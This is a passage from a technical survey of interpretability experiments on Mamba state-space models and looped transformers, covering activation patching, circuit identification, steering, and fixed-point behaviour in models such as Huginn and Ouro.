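Across 400 facts, the residual stream had strong effects at two sites. The early site was the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers. The late site was the last token of the prompt, where the effect jumped to 1.0 after layer 46 of 64. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, has the same two sites. Its MLPs, which process each token separately, act at the early site, and its attention acts at the late one. In Mamba, the state-space output acts at the late site, as attention does, but Sharma and colleagues found no component that acts specifically at the early site.

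They also tried to cut the connection between two particular tokens, which in a transformer only requires setting one attention weight to zero. They subtracted the exact contribution of the earlier token's convolved input to the state-space output at the later token. Information from the earlier token could often still reach the later one, because the convolution had also mixed it into the three tokens after it. They had to block a token's path to all later tokens at once instead, which disturbs everything in between.

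Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for a circuit in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model with 48 layers. In one example of their task, the prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the answer is Lucas. The model gets about 96% of such prompts right. They first replaced the input to every layer's convolution with activations from a corrupted prompt, then restored the original inputs one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of restored layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets.

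In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one token forward before it enters the state. Subtracting a name's average activation there and adding another name's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. This suggests a linear code, but it doesn't show that each name has its own subspace, because edits by addition also worked in small GRUs with a magnitude code. The circuit is partial, since Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open how earlier layers prepare the names and how later layers decode the answer.

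Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2024) studied induction, the ability to continue "A B … A" with B, in a 130-million-parameter model with 24 layers. They used path patching, which lets a swapped value affect the output only along chosen routes. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B (its score before conversion to a probability) by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. Replacing the state of layer 20, the next most consistent layer, lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0.

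The pair enters that state one token late. Patching the state-space input at A or B changed the logit by at most 0.01, while patching the input at the token after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. Someone who tested only the positions of A and B would wrongly conclude that layer 17 ignores those tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but they didn't measure how similar the circuits are.

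### Several sets of heads pass as the circuit

Researchers looking for a circuit often pick the units that respond most strongly to something and assume that these units cause the behavior being studied. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption on the *state sink*, Mamba's tendency to produce large timesteps (Δ) at boundary tokens such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. Every channel has its own Δ in the original design, Mamba-1, whereas groups of channels called heads share one in its successor, Mamba-2.

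For each unit and each of four token classes, Jiang and Zhang took the average input to Δ on that class, subtracted the average on other tokens, and checked whether the difference exceeded 0.5. Start specialists exceeded this threshold only for the start marker, and dual units exceeded it for exactly two classes. In the Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads (5%) are start specialists and 35% are dual.

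They registered their main predictions in advance, along with a grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, set of units, layers, task and random seed. They ran half of the grid and postponed two of the four tasks. The main intervention silences a set of units by setting their output gate to zero. They measured how much more this raised prediction error, in nats, than silencing the same number of random units. A one-nat rise in error means the probability of the correct token falls to about 37% of its former value.

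In Mamba-1, silencing the start specialists raised the error on the first eight tokens of a text by 3.76 nats at 130 million parameters and by 2.13 nats at 2.8 billion. In Mamba-2, the error rose by 1.12 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and by 1.84 nats at 2.7 billion. The shortcut seems to work in the models tested so far.

They then chose a second set of heads of the same size, this time simply by strength of activation. In the larger Mamba-2 model the two sets share only 13 of 254 heads, and in the smaller one 11 of 251. The table gives the rise in error for each set, for the shared heads, and for what remains of each set without them. (The values for the full specialist set differ slightly from those above because the random comparison sets differ.)

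| Heads silenced | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

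In every column, at least one of the probes misses heads that matter, so the specialists can't be *the* circuit. But calling the two sets separate circuits would be an exaggeration, because both keep an effect without the shared heads only in the last column. In the smaller model, the remaining specialists matter less than random heads do, so that set's effect seems to come from the 11 shared heads.

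Heads that respond similarly don't necessarily have similar functions either. The dual heads respond almost alike to start markers and newlines (a cosine similarity of about 0.9), but random heads from the same layers reach 0.82 to 0.86. On newlines in Wikipedia text, compared with silencing random heads, silencing the larger model's specialists raised the error by 7.42 nats more, and silencing its dual heads raised it by 5.79 nats less. On a more varied corpus, the figures were 1.57 more and 0.53 more, so the size of the contrast depends heavily on the text.

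The probe selected the specialists by their Δ, so the most surprising result is how little changing Δ affected the error. In Mamba-2, removing the token-dependent part of Δ, or replacing Δ with a median, changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Changing Δ is a much milder intervention, because a learned constant still sets a timestep, whereas silencing removes everything the heads contribute. The comparison shows that the heads matter for more than the Δ signal used to select them, but it doesn't show what else they do.

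The specialists also matter for memory. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and asked the model for it later. The larger Mamba-2 model succeeded in all 30 trials, but in none after they silenced the specialists. It still succeeded in all 30 when they instead silenced the same number of other heads with large Δ activations. In Mamba-1, this control also reduced the successes to zero, so the effect on this task wasn't specific to the specialists.

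Jiang and Zhang suspect that Mamba-2 spreads the work over overlapping sets of units because its channels share a gate. Coarser units alone don't explain the difference, since 29% of units were still start specialists when they randomly grouped Mamba-1 channels into as few units per layer as Mamba-2 has heads. But the two models also differ in state size and training data, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these differences.

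An alignment can assign many heads to one variable, so causal abstraction doesn't require a unique small set of heads. Choosing the alignment from a single probe is risky, because if two sets of heads carry the same variable and an experimenter swaps only one, the other keeps its base value and a correct algorithm may get a low IIA.

### Steering by amplification

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used interventions to improve a 130-million-parameter Mamba. They found a layer where a measure of how the parameters share the work rises sharply, and took this as a sign of a bottleneck. Within that layer, they selected activation subspaces that vary strongly across inputs and whose removal worsens predictions. They then multiplied these activations by 5 or by 2, depending on how much the removal had worsened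 predictions.

With settings tuned once per model on general text, amplification improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The gain is useful but is weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because the method selected 668 of 768 subspaces. The redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, also did better on several tests, but it changes many parts of the architecture at once. Amplification also can't show what the subspaces represent, because it doesn't replace a value with one from another input.

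### Whether anyone has tested a whole algorithm

Recurrence through time has changed patching less than one might expect. Researchers can still swap activations by layer and token if they account for the convolution's delay, but they have no simple way to cut a single connection between two tokens. None of these studies both states a complete algorithm for a Mamba language model and tests swaps of all the algorithm's variables.

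In the closest attempt, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on recall, using sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. A network could first store the key C at the position of its value and look it up later, or it could bring the answer to the final C in a single layer. Arora and colleagues corrupted the key and then restored the activity between two layers at one position. In transformers, restoring the activity at the value's position brought the probability of the right answer back to 100%. In the largest Mamba, this brought it to 5.4%, while restoring the activity at the final C brought it back to the full 90.3%.

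Swaps inside the first layer showed that Mamba also has two stages, but both within one layer. These swaps are proper interchange interventions on one variable, the stored key-value pair. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, the convolution carried the key to the token after its value, the same delay as in the language model. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) goes on to analyse such recall as a form of hashing, and derives how the sizes of the state and the embedding must grow with the vocabulary.

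To test induction in the language model, Wang and colleagues took the replacement state from a sequence in which A was followed by a different token, B′. Their tables show that B became less likely. The algorithm also predicts that the model will now answer B′, and a fuller test that checks this would be easy to run.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, come closer to such a prediction in larger models. They assign each word a direction in the state, based on how small changes to the state affect the model's final activity on average. When the model was asked about the US state where the Space Needle is located, "Seattle" was the top word according to these directions in one layer's state from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 between those two points.

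They then replaced one concept with another at every token of the prompt, in the middle half of the layers:

x_new = x + |x · a| (b − a),

where a and b are unit vectors for the old and new concept. When they edited both the state and the residual stream of Mamba-2, the new concept was among the model's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. But a model that uses the concept in a second step should give a different answer. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the answer should be Isaac, and the edited models often answered "Newton". With the newest version, Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well produced it in none.

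This doesn't refute the two-step algorithm. Without any edit, the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, so few edits could be expected to succeed. The directions are also derived from what makes the model say a word, and the second step may read the concept from different directions.

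## Small looped transformers, patched one loop at a time

A Mamba layer carries its state along the text, from token to token. A looped transformer carries its state through depth instead, by applying the same short stack of layers to all the tokens several times. If h(t) contains one vector for each token position after loop t, and e is the embedded input, then

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e),

where F is the shared stack. Some designs add e again at every loop, and others supply it only at the start. An ordinary, or untied, transformer of the same depth has separate weights for each layer. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compare a four-layer stack applied eight times, which has 3.2 million parameters, with an untied 32-layer model, which has 25.7 million.

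With two layers, A and B, and three loops, the unrolled diagram is:

```
         loop 1                 loop 2                 loop 3
h(0) → A → m(1) → B → h(1) → A → m(2) → B → h(2) → A → m(3) → B → h(3) → answer
```

Here m(t) is the activity between the two layers. The activity m(2) occurs once in the diagram, but each weight of layer A belongs to three mechanisms.

The same weights can do different work at each loop because they act on a different state. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a two-layer stack, looped six times, to follow the arrows of a ten-node graph for up to eight steps, and decoded the model's current prediction after every loop. In one model, the most common prediction advanced two nodes in each of loops 2 and 3, and one node in each of loops 4, 5 and 6. Naming "the second attention head of layer B" therefore doesn't identify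 a single computation, so an experimenter has to specify a position, a module and a loop.

Weight edits are harder to confine to one loop than patches are, because every loop shares the same weights. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find the MLP weights that mattered most in a chosen range of loops, then disturbed those weights. The damage accumulated from loop to loop and was no greater inside the chosen range than outside it. They call this mismatch between locating a computation and editing it a theorem for tied weights. Strictly, the theorem is only that every loop uses the edited weight. The edit's effect could still be confined to some loops if the neurons concerned were active only in the states that occur there, so the failure to confine the damage is an empirical finding about these weights in these models.

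### A frontier that moves through the sequence

Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers to multiply elements of a group, such as the 24 ways of rearranging four objects, and to output the running product at every position. If the task were addition, the input 2, 3, 1, 4 would require the outputs 2, 5, 6, 10. The trained models worked from left to right, although a network could instead combine the inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes five rounds for 32 inputs. Each loop extended the correct outputs by a roughly constant number of positions, which matched the rate required in training. Models with two loops per input advanced 0.51 positions per loop, those with one loop per input advanced 1.00, and those with one loop for every four inputs advanced 4.00, so one loop need not correspond to one step of the task.

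To test this frontier causally, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one loop and let the remaining loops run. In two models, the damage never reached earlier positions. This is probably automatic, because their main models have no position information and can recognise token order only if attention looks backward. More informatively, the answers at positions behind the frontier did not change, while the damage spread to positions ahead of it. The boundary between them moved at the speed already measured from the outputs. When they patched one module at a time, the first layer's attention carried nearly all the damage between positions, about ten times as much as the second layer's.

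Replacing states at random can show that a model depends on them, but it doesn't test a predicted answer. Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a test by copying the states behind the frontier from one input's run into another's. A model that only stores finished products should keep the copied ones. One model kept them at 97–100% of positions, but another, trained on a group of 60 elements, kept 2% and returned to its own input's products at 99%. Swapping states at a single loop would give this second model an IIA near zero even if the swap replaced exactly the right state, much as a brief disturbance faded in the two coupled units. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect in the language model Ouro, where edits in all remaining loops worked in 38% of cases and edits in a single loop worked in 21–29%.

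In a related experiment, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether patching produces the predicted answers (*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*). They trained looped transformers to run automata that give a new state and an output at every transition. The input contains the automaton's table and 32 symbols, and the answer for position k first appears at loop k. They copied one vector of 128 numbers, at position 8 after loop 8, from one run into another with the same table and the same later symbols. In each of ten models, all 237 pairs that could reveal a difference gave the predicted state and output at every position from 9 to 32, each read at the loop where it first appears.

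This swap could have failed, unlike a swap of a recurrent network's whole hidden state, because later positions could have read the base run's history from positions 1 to 7. The experiment shows that later positions rely on position 8.

### What a swap between loops tests

All these swaps copy a state to the same loop of another run. Copying a state to a different loop can test whether the state itself encodes how far the computation has progressed or whether the number of passes matters separately.

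If a looped transformer receives no loop number, copying the vectors at all positions from loop 3 into loop 7 of the same run must make loop 8 repeat exactly what loop 4 did. Running this experiment would therefore reveal nothing new. The state must record progress somewhere, and only swapping part of the state can show where. The models of Zhang, Wu, Zhou and their colleagues receive no loop number. Sesodia and colleagues instead add a learned vector for each loop number, so their network could rely on that vector rather than on progress recorded in the state. Copying the whole state between loops would test this, but they swapped only between runs at the same loop.

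The loops also have to be early enough that the state is still changing. After that, copying the state from one loop to the next has no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping a single loop did not change any correct answer in the 50 models they could test this way, although some of these models handled longer inputs far better than others.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) made partial swaps between loops. Their main task gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. For example, "Ada, teacher, employer, city" asks for the city of the employer of Ada's teacher. They trained the models on lists of up to 11 relations and supervised only the final answers. In the first of two designs, the model runs as many loops as there are input tokens, receives the input again at every loop, and outputs its answer at an end marker.

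Liang and colleagues could read the current entity by applying the model's output layer to the end marker after each loop. This suggests an algorithm that tracks the current entity and which relation comes next. At loop 5, counting from zero, the model should apply relation 6 to entity 5. The researchers changed each part separately, within the trained range and at a step beyond it.

| State copied | Predicted next entity | Correct within trained range | Correct beyond it |
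|---|---|---|---|
| End marker, from another input at the same loop | This input's next relation applied to the other input's entity | 100% | 95.2% |
| The relation just used, from one loop earlier | The same relation applied again | 100% | 91.5% |
| The relation due now, from one to four loops later | The following relation applied, skipping this one | 100% | 93.1% |

In the last row, copying relation 6's state from loop 9 into loop 5 makes the model use relation 7, just as copying it from loop 6 does, even though the unaltered model uses relation 10 at loop 9. The state seems to mark the relation as used without recording the loop. Both kinds of relation swap would follow if the model applied the first relation not marked as used.

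Two further interventions support the reading that loops affect this model's progress only by changing the relation tokens' states. Copying the end marker's activity between loops made the model choose the other loop's relation in only 0.9% of cases. When Liang and colleagues held all relation tokens at their states from loop 12, one attention head that tracks progress stayed on relation 13 for all the remaining loops.

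The mark also has a direction. Liang and colleagues estimated it by averaging, over relations 5 to 11, the difference between a relation's state when it is due and its state two loops later. At relation 14, which was not in that range, substituting the later state reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding the averaged difference to that later state restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4%.

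### The right value at the wrong age

The study's second design receives its input once, is trained with a random number of loops from two to eight, and stores entity k at the position of relation k. Its computation moves along the sequence like the frontier in the group task. Liang and colleagues copied the state at position 5 from a run with a different starting entity and held it fixed through all remaining loops. The final answer followed the new entity in 73.4% of cases, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 85.9%.

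Another swap used two runs that had the same entity at position 12 but had reached it by different routes. Under the algorithm, this swap should change nothing. The probability of the correct next entity still fell from 0.745 to 0.344, so the vector contains more than the entity.

The state contains its age, among other things. To test this, Liang and colleagues copied the state of an early entity to a later position and held it there for one loop. They compared a fresh state, taken when the entity first became readable, with a state taken from the same position five loops later. The score is the average probability of the predicted next entity, at the loop where that average was highest.

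| State placed at position 5 | Score for the next step |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.650 |
| Five loops older | 0.038 |
| Five loops older, plus the average fresh–old difference | 0.698 |
| Fresh, minus that difference | 0.031 |

The older state still decoded as the right entity in 96.9% of examples. The network can continue from only one of the two states, even though they would look interchangeable to someone who only decoded them. The same correction worked at position 12, beyond the trained range, raising the score from 0.016 to 0.555, but at position 16 the score reached only 0.115.

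Zhou and colleagues found this sensitivity to timing without using a second run. They froze every position at the vector it had when its answer first became readable. In models trained to keep their answers, this cut accuracy at the last position from 100% to 4.1%, which would not have happened if each vector had held only a finished value. Freezing each position two loops later brought accuracy back to 99.8%. Since the models receive neither positions nor loop numbers, they suggest that the changing vectors may also carry information about timing or order, which later positions use to find their predecessors. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

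### Patching where attention looks

A copied vector changes everything a position stores. Wu and colleagues made a narrower intervention inside attention. The output of an attention head is

z = αV,

where the pattern α says how strongly the head reads from each position and V contains what it reads there. An experimenter can copy α alone or the whole of z.

Suppose the source run is at node C in a graph where C leads to D, and the base run is at node A in another graph, where A leads to B and C leads to E. Copying the pattern from the source run should make the base run look up C in its own graph and answer E, while copying the output should bring over the source's answer, D. With one selected head, copying the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases and copying the output produced D in 80.9%, averaged over three models. The first result is particularly good evidence that the pattern carries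 information about where to read, because neither original run has E as its answer.

Wu and colleagues then asked whether patterns also determine how far a loop moves. After six loops, the model has its eight-step answer, u. They froze the network and trained two linear maps to alter the state before a seventh loop. The first map was trained to make the network output the node after u, and the second to make it output the node after that. The maps treat each token separately, so they can't follow an arrow themselves. On new graphs, the network output the intended node 99.6% of the time with the first map and 98.2% with the second.

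Next they swapped the second layer's attention patterns between the one-step and two-step runs, while each run kept its own values V.

| Run that receives the patterns | Answer predicted by the swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Two steps | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| Two-step | One step | 0.5% | 78.5% |

These figures are averages over three models. Wu and colleagues chose two of the models because the predictions of both advanced at both speeds. In the third model, the researchers' original case, the swaps succeeded 45.4% and 60.9% of the time.

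Attention patterns can therefore largely determine whether the model takes one step or two. But the trained maps created both states, so the swap doesn't show that patterns explain why the unaltered model moves two nodes at loop 3 and one at loop 5. Copying patterns between those two loops would test that directly. Wu and colleagues did swap patterns between loops in Ouro. Placing patterns from loop 2 in loop 4 produced none of 256 correct answers, while patterns from a steered loop 4 produced 248.

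The computations a map can select depend on how the model was trained. When Wu and colleagues trained models to give the next node after every loop, a map could make the extra loop take one step in 100% of cases and two steps in 13.2%. In models trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. They conclude that the maps select among computations the network has learned. This is plausible, though a more flexible map might have produced other computations too.

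### Whether the loops run an algorithm

None of the three main studies reports an IIA for a complete algorithm, but their experiments imply the following high-level models.

| Study | Implied variables | What the experimenters swapped | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A product at each position, and how far the frontier has moved | Whole states, at one position or for all positions behind the frontier | No reported test of whether later positions continue from the copied products |
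| Liang and colleagues, first design | The current entity, and a used mark on each relation | Both, one at a time | Scored after one loop, not at the final answer |
| Liang and colleagues, second design | An entity at each position, and whether it is fresh | Whole states, with a separate edit for freshness | The entity never moves without the rest of the vector |
| Wu and colleagues | The current node, and the number of steps to take | Attention patterns and head outputs | Step sizes tested only in steered runs |

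The first design of Liang and colleagues comes closest to establishing an algorithm. They changed both variables and predicted the resulting entity in advance, often one that neither run would have produced. But each copied vector holds 256 numbers. A successful swap shows that the entity is encoded somewhere among them, but not whether it occupies a few directions or is mixed with timing and traces of earlier tokens. DAS could search for a smaller subspace where a swap changes the entity but not its age, but none of these studies ran such a search.

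Whole-state swaps can also succeed when a model doesn't implement the proposed algorithm. Sesodia and colleagues trained models to follow a shuffled list of arrows, then copied the state at the answer position between runs with the same arrows but different starting nodes. In two of three models, the receiving run always gave the source's answer once the swap came after the second loop. The algorithm predicts this result, but so does the hypothesis that the copied state already contains information about the source's whole path. Using a source with different arrows distinguishes these explanations, because under the algorithm the receiving run should continue from the node the source had reached, following the receiving run's own arrows. Only one of five models did this.

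Success on longer inputs also doesn't show that a model follows the intended steps. Liang and colleagues also used a task that repeatedly multiplies a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder. If the next step multiplies by 5, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 10, every even number leads to 1 and every odd number to 6, so the model needs to remember only whether the number is even. With remainders after division by 50, the first design answered longer inputs correctly although its early intermediate values were hard to decode. A model that stores 4 and one that stores only "even" would both pass swaps scored on the final answer, so these swaps can't distinguish them.

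Even the best-supported algorithm describes its network only over a limited range. The first design's final answers on the relation task were 100% correct with 12 input tokens, 70.3% with 20 and 1.6% with 30. Liang and colleagues traced part of this failure to the end marker's state, which the longer input had corrupted. When they replaced that state in a 30-token input with the end marker's state from a 20-token input containing the same first 20 tokens, accuracy on the next step, averaged over relations 12 to 19, rose from 5.5% to 83.6%.

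## Language models that reuse their layers in a loop

The looped transformers in the previous section each learned one small task. Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025, are looped models that handle ordinary text. Their weights are openly available, and much of the research on looping in language models uses them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares their designs, and *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives the amounts of training text.

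| | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.6 billion |
| Layers in the loop | 4, between 2 opening and 2 closing layers that run once | All 24 or 48 |
| Loops in training | A random number, about 32 on average | 4 |
| Embedded text | Enters again at every loop | Enters only at the start |
| State before the first loop | Random numbers | The embedded text |
| Training signal | Prediction after the last loop | Prediction after every loop |
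| Training text | 800 billion tokens | 7.7 trillion tokens |

Looping gives a model more computation per word without adding to the text it generates. Most language models instead get extra computation by generating a chain of thought, which people can read. Blayney and colleagues warn that when this work moves into hidden states, people lose control over a model's reasoning and the ability to interpret it.

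### Reading Huginn's intermediate states

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They gave it arithmetic questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and decoded its state after every layer over 16 loops, using two decoders. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the state, while what they call the coda lens runs the model's last two layers first.

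The two decoders gave different outputs for the same states. After the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only one decoder would wrongly conclude that the numbers disappear and return in every loop.

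Lu and colleagues then followed the intermediate result (6 in the example) and the final one (7) through the loops, using the better decoder for each layer. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should become readable before 7. On 67 questions Huginn answered correctly, both results became readable within the first few loops, with the final one ranked higher. In most examples the order reversed briefly around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

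Extra loops didn't replace written reasoning either. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K's school mathematics problems directly, it solved 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under looser marking of the answer format.

These results make a readable chain of thought in Huginn unlikely, at least on this task, but they don't rule out a hidden one. Both decoders look for the intermediate result in a form close to an output word, and four layers may be enough to finish a small multiplication within one loop. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may miss subtler reasoning and suggest trying activation patching next.

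Later evidence partly contradicts this, especially for Ouro. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* uses a decoder built from Jacobians averaged over many texts. When Ouro had to name the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", decoding its first loop gave only words such as "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, appeared in the second loop and stayed. This looks like an intermediate step.

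Huginn also needed more loops for harder questions. But on a longer version of the riddle, about the currency used before 2002, it wrongly answered "the euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared at any depth. Huginn succeeded in only 5 of 90 cases in a swap test on two-step questions. It may therefore lack the intermediate step on many questions, as Lu and colleagues suspected, while Ouro sometimes has one.

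### A resting point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues studied how the state moves instead of what it contains. Suppose a loop consists of layers A and B, and running both leaves a state X unchanged:

B(A(X)) = X.

Applying A to both sides gives A(B(A(X))) = A(X), so the state after layer A, Y = A(X), also returns to itself after a full loop. The same argument works for any number of layers. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state cycles through these points on every loop.

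For example, if the state is a single number, layer A could add the input e to it and layer B could halve the result. With e = 3 and a starting state of 0, the state after each layer is 3, 1.5, 4.5, 2.25, 5.25, 2.63 and so on. It approaches 6 after every A and 3 after every B. The state keeps changing between layers, but each loop comes closer to repeating the one before.

Attention settles along with the state because the weights are the same in every loop. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound that amounts to

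change in attention pattern ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in state,

where B limits the size of the layer's input, κ measures its query and key weights, and d is the size of an attention head. Once the state barely changes from loop to loop, each head reads from nearly the same words every time. In the small looped models, one head could do different work in different loops. In a settled language model, an experimenter can describe a head's role without naming the loop.

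### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K questions with their solutions, and measured the distance between each earlier state and the last one. The states settled quickly in Huginn, in Parcae (a looped model designed for stability), and in a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop its middle layers. They kept drifting in Ouro 1.4B, whose attention patterns were still similar across the first eight loops but changed at later ones.

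The states of some tokens in Huginn circle or slide instead of settling. This happened to 0.02% of tokens on the full GSM8K test set, and to 0.14% when a long prompt told the model to act as a thoughtful assistant named Huginn. With that prompt, 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend on them, but unsettled tokens were rare under every setting they tried.

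Re-entering the input at every loop seems to be the main reason that models settle. In untrained 12-layer networks, it produced fixed points with most ways of normalising (rescaling) the state, and no network settled without it. Ouro's way of normalising prevented settling even with the input added. A simplified update shows what the input does:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e,

where A and B are now matrices and e is the embedded input. In three converted models the spectral radius of A was between 0.45 and 0.52, below the limit of 1 for settling. Without the input term, A is the identity matrix in the designs this formula covers, so its spectral radius is exactly 1. The input also makes the resting point depend on the question. In the one-number example, leaving out e would bring every run to 0.

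Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of the spectral radius by training small Parcae models with the radius fixed, using at most 16 loops. With a radius of 0.25, predictions stayed equally good far beyond 16 loops, but with a radius of 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions worsened. This fits the released models, since extra loops harm Ouro's performance but leave Huginn's unchanged or slightly better.

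### Whether a swap survives

Settling has opposite effects on two kinds of swap. In the one-number example, suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 5, so the settled states after layer B are also 3 and 5. An experimenter can copy the source's state once, or replace the input that enters the loop and keep it replaced.

| Loops after the swap | State copied once | Input replaced and held |
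|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 4.88 |
| Eventually | 3 | 5 |

An early copy of the state disappears before the answer, but a late copy still affects the answer. Replacing the input works whenever enough loops remain.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* applies the second kind of swap to Huginn. The researchers took three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and replaced one prompt's embedded input with the other's from a chosen loop onwards. The final answer changed to the other prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one was close to the top within about four.

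This result suggests that Huginn recomputes its answer from the input at every loop and retains the previous computation for about two loops. Decoders can read the answer from the state in every loop after it first appears, but this does not show that the state stores it. If the state had stored the answer, replacing the input at loop 12 would not have changed it.

Weakening the input led to the same conclusion. When the input was cut to a quarter of its normal strength or less, Huginn's predicted next word changed for all eight prompts, even when only the last four loops were affected. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because Huginn never normally receives such a weak input and might fail for that reason alone.

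An equilibrium model can describe Huginn only if Huginn reaches the same resting state from every starting point. In the swap, each of the 30 runs continued from a state that belonged to another question and still reached the new question's answer, as an equilibrium model predicts. However, the test used only three pairs of prompts and compared answers, not whole states.

The researchers wrote concepts into Huginn's state in windows ending at loops 4, 8, 12 and 16. Editing only the last window worked exactly as well as editing all four. When an edit redirected concepts that Huginn had computed itself, Huginn named them in 98% of trials, but in 97 trials it never named a concept that the researchers had inserted from outside. None of the work discussed here copies Huginn's whole state from another question at an early loop while leaving the input unchanged. The one-number example and the edits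 both suggest that such a copy would vanish.

Ouro undoes early edits for a different reason. Its training makes the state after every loop suitable for predicting the next word, and the following loop converts this state back into a working form. "Italy" was present in both the second and third loops, but a linear map fitted between them did not carry it across. An edit to the working form in one loop can therefore fail to reach the next, so edits worked best when they covered all remaining loops. Since Ouro doesn't receive the text again, it must restore the original concept from parts of the state that the edit left unchanged.

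### The dispute over training for fixed points

Researchers disagree about whether looped models should settle to a fixed point. Some, including Ouro's developers, use a small, fixed number of loops, while others train models to approach fixed points and run many more loops. At the end of September 2026, Huang, Shi and colleagues argued in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* for training models to approach fixed points, mainly because models trained this way need fewer computing resources to train and run.

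Huang and colleagues' main test is in effect a large swap between loops. When a transformer generates text, it stores keys and values for each word, which later words use for attention. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop. They kept only the final loop's set and used it in every loop, so a new word in its first loop attends to the final-loop keys and values of earlier words. If those keys and values settle in an early loop, the swap changes little.

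They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters and ran them for five loops on GSM8K. In the table, "spread" means training also rewarded a wide range of loop counts.

| Training | Stored keys and values | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always five loops | Every loop | 50.6% |
| Always five loops | Final loop only | 21.2% |
| Random number, Huginn's distribution, average five | Final loop only | 47.6% |
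| Learned distribution, average near five, without spread | Final loop only | 36.5% |
| Learned distribution, average near five, with spread | Final loop only | 47.9% |
| No loop, 12 separate layers | Every layer | 48.8% |

Training over varied depths preserves most of the accuracy with a third of the stored data. The model trained at a fixed depth is still the most accurate in the table when it can store everything, so these figures don't show that fixed points improve reasoning. Across seven other tests, the last of the looped models matched the fixed-depth model's average despite storing less.

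The drop from 50.6% to 21.2% suggests that an intervention can disrupt a looped model just by inserting values from the wrong loop iteration. The final keys and values come from the same run and the same words, and differ only in their iteration. In the small looped models, too, inserting the right entity from the wrong iteration could stop the computation. Models trained towards fixed points should tolerate such mismatches better, but they should also erase early changes to the state.

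Even in Huginn, the words of one text settle at different loops. Huang and colleagues counted a word as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop, and found that later words often settled before earlier ones. A swap at one loop can therefore affect some positions that are still changing and others that have settled.

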